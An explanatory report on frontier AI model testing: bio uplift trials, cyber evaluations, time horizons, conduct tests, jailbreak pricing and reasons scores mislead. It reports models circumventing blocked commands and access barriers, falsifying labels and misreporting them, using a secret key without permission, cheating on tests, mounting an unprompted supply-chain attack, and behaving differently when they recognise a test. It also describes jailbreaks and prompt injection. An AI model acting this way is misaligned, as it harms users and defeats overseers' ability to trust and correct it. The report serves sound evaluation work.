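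Astra's result on tacit knowledge depends on how the testers treat refusals. The model refused so many of these questions that it falls well below the baseline if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as correct. OpenAI counts them as correct to get a cautious estimate, although the model may not have known all the answers it withheld. SecureBio excludes refused questions when it scores its virology test, on which a pre-release version of Astra got 57.8%.

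OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four baselines and rated it High as a precaution. The virology result is good evidence that the model can diagnose written laboratory problems better than most virologists. It is weaker evidence that the model would help novices, because experts wrote the questions and included the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, and recognise a bad answer.

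For the Critical threshold, which concerns helping experts create new threats, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored below the company's provisional pass mark on all four current tests. OpenAI based the marks for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and conceded that these marks were difficult to set. The mark for the protein test, for example, was 0.60.

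In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker, follows up on the model's answers, and judges whether its advice would work in practice. This lets testers explore what a fixed set of questions misses, but it takes longer than an automated test, and another specialist might judge the same conversation differently. It can also correct a misleading score. Astra earned full marks for a response in one of SecureBio's tests, but the nonprofit's expert reviewers found possible problems with the plan's efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it was practical.

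### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial measures uplift directly by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off.

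The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The researchers' main measure, which they had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 (loosely, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well).

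The trial found no clear difference, but this doesn't show that the models gave no help. The interval includes both a doubling of the completion rate and a fall of three-quarters, but not a tripling. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for many more completions than the nine they got, and with so few, one or two lucky participants could change the comparison.

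The result rules out some of the larger effects that people expected. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group would finish, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, far below both figures. Under these conditions, the models of mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete the whole sequence.

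Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. The upper limit happens to match the one for the core sequence, which was calculated separately. The combined estimate uses more of the evidence, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

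Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people in the AI group grew less convinced over the eight weeks that the AI was helping them.

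The trial can't show how close anyone came to making a weapon, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. More skilled users might also have got more out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design but had no authority over it.

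A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), questions the most natural explanation for the small effect, that novices lacked the manual skill to follow good advice. It draws on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and focuses on the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right pieces on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task. The rest seemed to have failed in the lab work.

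The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. That figure is probably somewhat high for the group as a whole, because people who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Still, it shows that the models' errors held the group back, as well as the novices' lack of skill at the bench.

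Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and cope better with vague questions. They expect a new trial might find more uplift, but better advice in computer-based tests doesn't prove that people would do better work in a laboratory. In November 2026 they still described trials with more advanced models as future work. OpenAI had said in September that further laboratory studies might change its precautionary High rating for Astra.

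### Hacking challenges and simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because a practice network can run the same software as a real one and a program can verify a break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, some tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, while others require more than ten years of it.

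No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each task tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many computers. An attacker who can do each step separately may still lose track of the plan or fail to recover from a mistake.

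To test the whole sequence, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, move from machine to machine and take complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

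Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI points out that its estimate of the best available capability changed without the release of a new model.

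Other developers' models soon reached a similar level. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later gave the figure as three of ten. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then had the best result on the network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

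The average number of steps completed is useful because even a failed attempt adds information, but it doesn't show why a model stopped. AISI notes that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower's network, so its failure there revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

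The simulated networks are also easier targets than well-run real ones. They have no staff or defensive software trying to stop the intruder, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. From its first results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to future tests.

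Some testers use real products with no planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Results in these tests still depend on the settings. In one case Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's protective sandbox. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary installation.

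The firm groups its challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions did not match the models' results very well. Astra solved 30% of the challenges rated Medium and 39% of those rated Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. A developer that relied on success at Easy challenges as an early warning could fail to anticipate a model that solves some Hard challenges more readily.

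### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few, and chance can make two equally good models look different. To see how much, suppose that a model has a fixed true success rate, *p*, and that each of its *n* attempts is independent. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for such results, contains every value of *p* that satisfies

|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The right-hand side is the largest gap that chance would usually produce between the observed and true rates. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and from about 31% to 83% for six in ten.

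These ranges overlap considerably, so the scores on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was better at that attack. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is further evidence of a real improvement. Irregular's larger test gives a much clearer result. Astra succeeded in 86 of 226 challenges, which gives an interval of about 32% to 45%, well above the 11% to 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

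A model that fails every attempt in a test may also still be able to do the task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. A tester who sees no success in ten attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 26%.

A much lower rate could still matter to an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing every attempt in a ten-attempt test, so the testers would probably never see it succeed. But its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. AISI puts the cost of a full 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 50 attempts would cost about $4,250.

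Real attempts are not fully independent, however. If a model lacks knowledge it needs to break in, it may fail every time, and 50 attempts will be little better than one. A failed attack can also alert the defenders, who may block the next one. The calculation fits an attacker who can practise in private on a copy of the target, or who can try many similar targets and needs to break into only one. For them, the chance of at least one success in many attempts is a better guide than the average success rate, and testers often report both. On a test of analysing compiled programs, for example, OpenAI reports Astra's success rate for a single attempt and for the best of four.

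### AI research and the time horizon

Tests of AI research ability use coding and research tasks that a program can score. The Frontier Model Forum gives SWE-bench and RE-Bench as examples. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems that users have reported in public software projects. In RE-Bench, METR compares a model's solutions to research engineering tasks with those of human experts.

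These tasks measure only part of what the developers fear. A program can check whether code runs faster or a bug is fixed, but it can't easily judge whether someone has chosen a worthwhile question or noticed that an experiment was misleading. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement refers to the help that a very good research engineer gives colleagues, and some of that work has no clear score. A model could also speed up research less than its score suggests if people have to plan and check everything it does.

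METR also developed a measure, called the time horizon, that puts very different tasks on one scale. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. This does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it can replace the expert for that long.

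To estimate a horizon, testers time experts on a range of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. A common curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the rate is one half. Many practical uses call for greater reliability, so testers also calculate the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. If *b* is 1, this is only a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a horizon of four hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of one hour.

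AISI applies the method to hacking, using the 80% standard. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a security expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's collection, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the resulting estimates understate what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

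The human timings are another source of error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on specialists' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. A different set of long tasks, or faster experts, could give a noticeably different horizon. Two tasks that take people the same time may also differ in difficulty for a model, since some quick tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy.

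The trend over many models is more reliable than the figure for any one of them, as long as the testers keep the method the same. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The institute calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

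## How a model's conduct and its safeguards are tested

Hacking and biology tests measure what a model can do for someone who has full control of it. The risk of harm also depends on what the model does when nobody has asked for an attack, and on whether its safeguards stop someone who asks for one. A very capable model that follows its instructions and has strong filters may be less dangerous than a weaker model that any criminal can persuade to help.

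### Scripted scenarios

The simplest conduct tests are short scripted scenarios in which breaking a rule would make the job easier. OpenAI built one for GPT-6 Astra around Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent, Codex, in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. Each run starts just after a command has been blocked. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer method, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a gap in the checker's settings. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, while Astra failed in none.

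Astra did less well against ordinary obstacles, such as an "access denied" message. It looked for a way round them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that the stakes in these scenes were mostly low and that controls it had switched off for the test would probably have stopped many of the attempts. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. Astra had a perfect record against one kind of barrier but failed about one time in five against another, which is a reason not to generalise from any single scene.

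Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so its true rate under those instructions is below about 1 in 6,700, with 95% confidence. But when Apollo asked about earlier falsifications, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra often recognised that it was being tested, so the group did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence of how the model behaves in general.

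### Simulated workplaces and replayed tasks

Longer tests put the model in a mock office with email, messaging, a web browser and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. The testers counted outcomes such as unapproved purchases, leaked data and deleted files. They ran each model with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. Ordinary users get the policy by default.

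| Share of tasks with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unapproved purchases, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unapproved purchases, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's, probably because Astra already did most of what the policy asks. These results therefore apply to a model together with its instructions. A business that writes its own instructions and leaves out the policy could see a much higher rate of unapproved purchases than the default figures, particularly with the older model.

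Mock offices contain only the temptations that testers thought of. To find out how a model behaves in ordinary work, OpenAI replays tasks its staff have already given to Codex. It keeps the conversation up to a certain point and has the new model produce the next turn. Another AI model simulates the software's responses, so a destructive command does no damage. A monitoring model then reads the new model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and grades any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

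Over 54,218 replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission. Although Astra had fewer flags in total, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

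Astra's rate is about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks. That is low for any one user, but a company that ran a million similar tasks could expect roughly 630 serious flags. The estimate depends on the monitor, which can miss misconduct or flag harmless work. Each replay covers only one turn, so problems that build up over a long job may not appear. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging internal use than public release, because customers give the model different work.

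Developers can also use replays to forecast how often a problem will occur after launch, then check the forecast later. According to AI Brief (2026), OpenAI tested its method on about 1.3 million anonymised conversations across several releases and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, if the method predicted 10 cases of a fault in every 100,000 conversations, the true number would fall between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. Few other conduct tests have been compared with what happened after release. But the method works best for fairly common faults, because even a large sample may contain no example of a rare disaster.

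### The UK institute's supply-chain test

Some of the most worrying conduct has appeared in tests designed to measure something else. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AISI found that every model it tested for hacking ability sometimes tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

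Some of these actions reached beyond the simulated network. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during AISI's tests while looking for a way into the network. AISI had given the model live internet access to download tools, but had not told it exactly how it could use that access. AISI thinks this may have contributed.

AISI then built a simulation of the problem. The model gets a hard hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, along with internet access that seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generate everything the model sees, so it can't reach a real system. The testers watch for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. In some runs, Astra invented identities and made useful contributions to a simulated public software project to win its developers' trust, then tried to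 get malicious code accepted.

On 28 September AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked the models for such an attack.

How often Astra attacks outside targets depends heavily on its instructions. In OpenAI's system card results, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Clear instructions are a simple and effective precaution, but customers often leave things out, and a model that acts as if anything not forbidden is allowed is risky to leave unsupervised.

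AISI's comparison points the opposite way from OpenAI's. In OpenAI's test with a planted shortcut, Sol attacked the surrounding systems in more than half the runs and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the two tests offer different temptations. Astra's greater skill may explain part of the gap in AISI's test, since completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Astra may also have attacked because it suspected the targets were fake, which would make the result less alarming. AISI is still studying that effect. Until it has an answer, OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol applies only to the situations OpenAI tested.

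### Attacking the safeguards

A jailbreak is a method of getting forbidden help from a model. Testers can attack the model alone, to see how well its training resists jailbreaks, or the complete product with its filters and account monitoring. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of Astra cover the model alone, so they measure only one layer of protection.

Some of these tests use a fixed list of hostile requests, which makes it easy to compare models but can make a new one look better than it is. Astra refused far more disguised cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's automated attackers had written the requests on that list to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacker it had not used in training.

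Real attackers also adapt, so in OpenAI's harder tests an automated attacker reads each answer and changes its approach. The model passes only if it gives no dangerous help in any of a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding because even a small failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. In a separate internal test of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to obey, OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000.

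Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, used a different and apparently harder set of 1,810. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can block repeat attackers by closing their accounts, which is one reason to test the complete product as well as the model.

Human red-teamers try approaches that automated attackers miss. Some developers also pay outsiders bounties for reporting working jailbreaks. A bounty can attract far more people than a company could hire, and it gives them a reason to report what they find instead of selling it. But an unclaimed bounty is reassuring only if skilled people seriously tried to win it. Developers can add each jailbreak found to a permanent set of tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes checking Astra against jailbreaks from earlier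 rounds. Testers also have to check that the model answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

### The price of a general jailbreak

A jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a field is much more dangerous than one that works on a single request, because an attacker can keep using it through all the steps of a plan. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared how much it costs to find such a "universal" jailbreak for four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or hacking.

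*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reports that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold between models. It was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those two above $14,200.

The comparison is useful because FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions and had no product of its own to sell. A price is easier to interpret than a refusal rate because it relates to what an attacker could afford. As in capability tests, a success proves more than a failure, so the high prices are weaker evidence than the low ones. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model, all based on publicly known methods, and left out more complex and expensive attacks, so somebody with a new idea might succeed for much less than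 $14,200.

FAR.AI also did not measure whether the answers would have helped a real attacker. A model with poor safeguards and little knowledge of weapons could be very cheap to jailbreak and still pose little danger. The prices therefore need to be read alongside capability results. The reverse is also true, because someone refused by one company's model can try another's.

### Testing with and without safeguards

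*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at FAR.AI, had already proposed that developers test two versions of each model and report both results together. Testing a version that refuses nothing shows how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed, and then testing the protected version shows how well the safeguards work. Each combination of results calls for a different response.

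| | Usually refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the dangerous ability** | Offer restricted access through an API, and protect the weights from theft. *2024 example: o1* | Strengthen the safeguards before any release. *2024 example: GPT-4o* |
| **Lacks the dangerous ability** | Release is low-risk, perhaps even with published weights. *2024 examples: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro* | Release may be safe now, but fix the safeguards before building a more capable model. *No 2024 example* |

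The four models in these examples are long out of date, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the paper, calls the thresholds arbitrary, so the examples are only illustrative. The researchers counted a model as dangerous if it correctly answered more than 60% of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and as compliant if it helped with more than 20% of 39 openly dangerous requests. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they chose multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models with safeguards would still answer them.

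GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the chemistry questions, so a capability test alone would have rated them about equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A refusal test alone would have missed that o1 knew considerably more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused about as often. The classifications also depend on the threshold. If it were 80% for chemistry, none of the models would count as dangerous, and GPT-4o would move to the bottom right of the table.

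One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. A model's refusals hardly matter if it can't help make a weapon, and nor does its hidden ability if its safeguards are reliable. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers prepare for later models and for the failure of a safeguard. A developer that finds weak refusals in a harmless model has time to fix them. They also concede that a version without safeguards is a security risk, because anyone who stole it would have nothing to bypass, and they recommend strict limits on who can use it.

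Another objection is that tests run without safeguards can overstate the risk of the product people use. OpenAI makes this point about several of its Astra tests, which it ran without the protections that apply to customers' requests. One of these was the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round an obstacle in 64% of runs, and a reader who took that figure as the rate for ordinary users would be badly misled.

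The objection is a good reason to label results clearly and to publish the protected figure next to the unprotected one, but the unprotected figure is still needed. Thieves who steal a model's weights don't get its filters, and anyone who downloads an openly published model can train the refusals out of it. Some legitimate customers, such as the vetted users of GPT-6 Cyber, also get fewer protections than the public, so results from a heavily filtered product would understate what they can do with the model. Repeating the obstacle test with the protections on would show how many of Sol's attempts they stop.

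## Why a test can give the wrong answer

Comparing a model with and without its safeguards is useful only if both scores are right, and many things can make a score wrong. An error that makes a model look more dangerous than it is results in a delay or unnecessary filters, while one that makes it look safer than it is can lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Weak elicitation

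A capability score is too low if testers fail to draw out the model's full ability. They can't measure the whole shortfall, because nobody knows what the model could do with the best possible tools and instructions, but they can change one condition and see how much the result changes. *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card, describes hacking tests in which Claude Opus 5 was close to the stronger Claude Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit, so a two-hour test alone would have missed much of the gap.

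Anthropic attributed some of Opus 5's weaker biology results to its tendency to check its work needlessly and over-engineer tasks. In one 24-hour study costing $10,000, the model was idle for eight hours. Mowshowitz objects that a sensible user would have noticed and told it to continue. If he is right, the result shows what the model does without supervision and understates what it could do for a competent attacker.

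Developers try to reduce this error with better tools and longer runs, and sometimes they admit that they haven't succeeded. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it lacked high confidence that it had drawn out its models' ability to commit sabotage. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card, the company again did too little to draw out this ability in one sabotage test to trust the result, and it had no other test to replace it. He would assume from then on that new models have the ability, since a model with something to hide would have good reason to fail the test.

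### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The company has retired the two hacking tests it used for its High threshold and is considering retiring two of its four biology question sets. On a saturated test, a more capable new model looks no better than the last one. The test also can no longer help rule out a danger, because every new model scores near the top.

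Harder tests take time to write, and until they are ready the developer has to rely on judgement. Anthropic's tests of whether a model can work autonomously are fully saturated, according to *Claude Opus 5*. The company judged that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5, which had not crossed the remaining thresholds, and concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed them either. This is reasonable if the judgement about Mythos 5 was sound. But a company that only compares each model with the previous one could pass a threshold in small steps, none of which looks large enough to matter.

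A company can also survey its own researchers on whether the model could do a colleague's job. They see the model work on real problems, which gives them evidence that no set of test questions can. But they may own shares in the company, which could bias their answers, and the survey has no known correct answers to check the responses against.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

If a model saw a test's answers during training, its score will be too high. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a known browser flaw. Astra failed to exploit it, but then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to break in. Astra did run its own code on the target, but it relied partly on memory, so the result is weaker evidence that it could exploit an unpublished flaw. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score might be inflated for this reason.

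The company then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so leaked answers can't explain the whole improvement. Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks.

Careless design can give an answer away too. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and a reader who saw only the scores could not have found it.

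Marking errors can also make a score too high or too low. OpenAI found that the public grading program for one hacking test could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, so it added a second AI model to investigate. A test of DNA design used another computer model's predictions as the correct answers, so a strong model could gain marks by copying mistakes in those predictions. Some errors last until after the release. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

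### A model that changes after the test

Outside testers often get an early version of a model. The UK's AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research had a near-final version of Astra. More training usually adds ability, so an early test tends to understate what the released model can do. AISI's results for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are consistent with this.

Late training can also lower a score by teaching the model to refuse more questions. OpenAI attributed most of the jump in some of Astra's refusal-adjusted biology scores to a change in its refusals rather than to new knowledge. Developers deal with this by testing several checkpoints and repeating the important tests on the final one.

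The same model can later be used in a different kind of product. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card. The appendix covers dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Testing a model that stops when its task ends may not predict how it will behave when it runs continuously.

### Three results from one set of runs

Scoring rules can matter more than any of these errors. METR (2026) set out to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

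| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, about 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

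METR normally counts a run that broke the task's rules as a failure, because the run did not demonstrate the skill being tested. But the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there, and then this method gives too low a figure. Counting the run as a success credits the model with weeks of expert work that it didn't do, although finding the shortcut may have taken considerable skill of another kind. Leaving such runs out avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval for that method extends to more than five years of full-time work.

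METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also suspects that the instructions and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could get different figures from the same model.

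### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the errors described so far, some errors can arise because a model recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It matters most for conduct tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises one.

Suppose that a model would misbehave in a share *r* of real jobs, that it recognises a share *a* of tests, and that it behaves perfectly whenever it does. The testers will then observe

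observed rate = *r* × (1 − *a*).

The true rate is twice the observed rate if the model recognises half its tests, and 20 times the observed rate if it recognises 95% of them. Apollo found signs of test awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. On the assumptions above, the 17 falsifications Apollo saw in 10,000 runs would imply about 34 in 10,000 runs of ordinary use. The correction could be much larger, because the 50.6% includes only samples in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

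An alarming test result is harder to explain away than a reassuring one. A model that behaves well may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test, but a model that misbehaves has done so despite any reason it had to look good. The main exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks the targets are fake, a possibility AISI is investigating in its supply-chain test. Even that explanation would offer limited reassurance, since models can mistake real systems for fake ones. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their permitted limits.

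The rate at which models show awareness of being tested varies with the test, but it has generally risen. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in one set of tests in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. In OpenAI's replays of its staff's coding tasks, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. The GPT-6.2 system card reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Google found much more awareness in Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, and mixed evidence on whether it affected the results. Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching the level at which a model might evade human oversight unless the company added safeguards.

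A fall in how often models mention being tested is not necessarily good news, because they may recognise a test without saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but AISI found that it was better at spotting a test when asked. A model's written reasoning may also be a less complete record than it used to be. AISI estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. Leaked problems may have inflated the estimate. A model that can solve such problems without writing any reasoning can probably also recognise a test without mentioning it.

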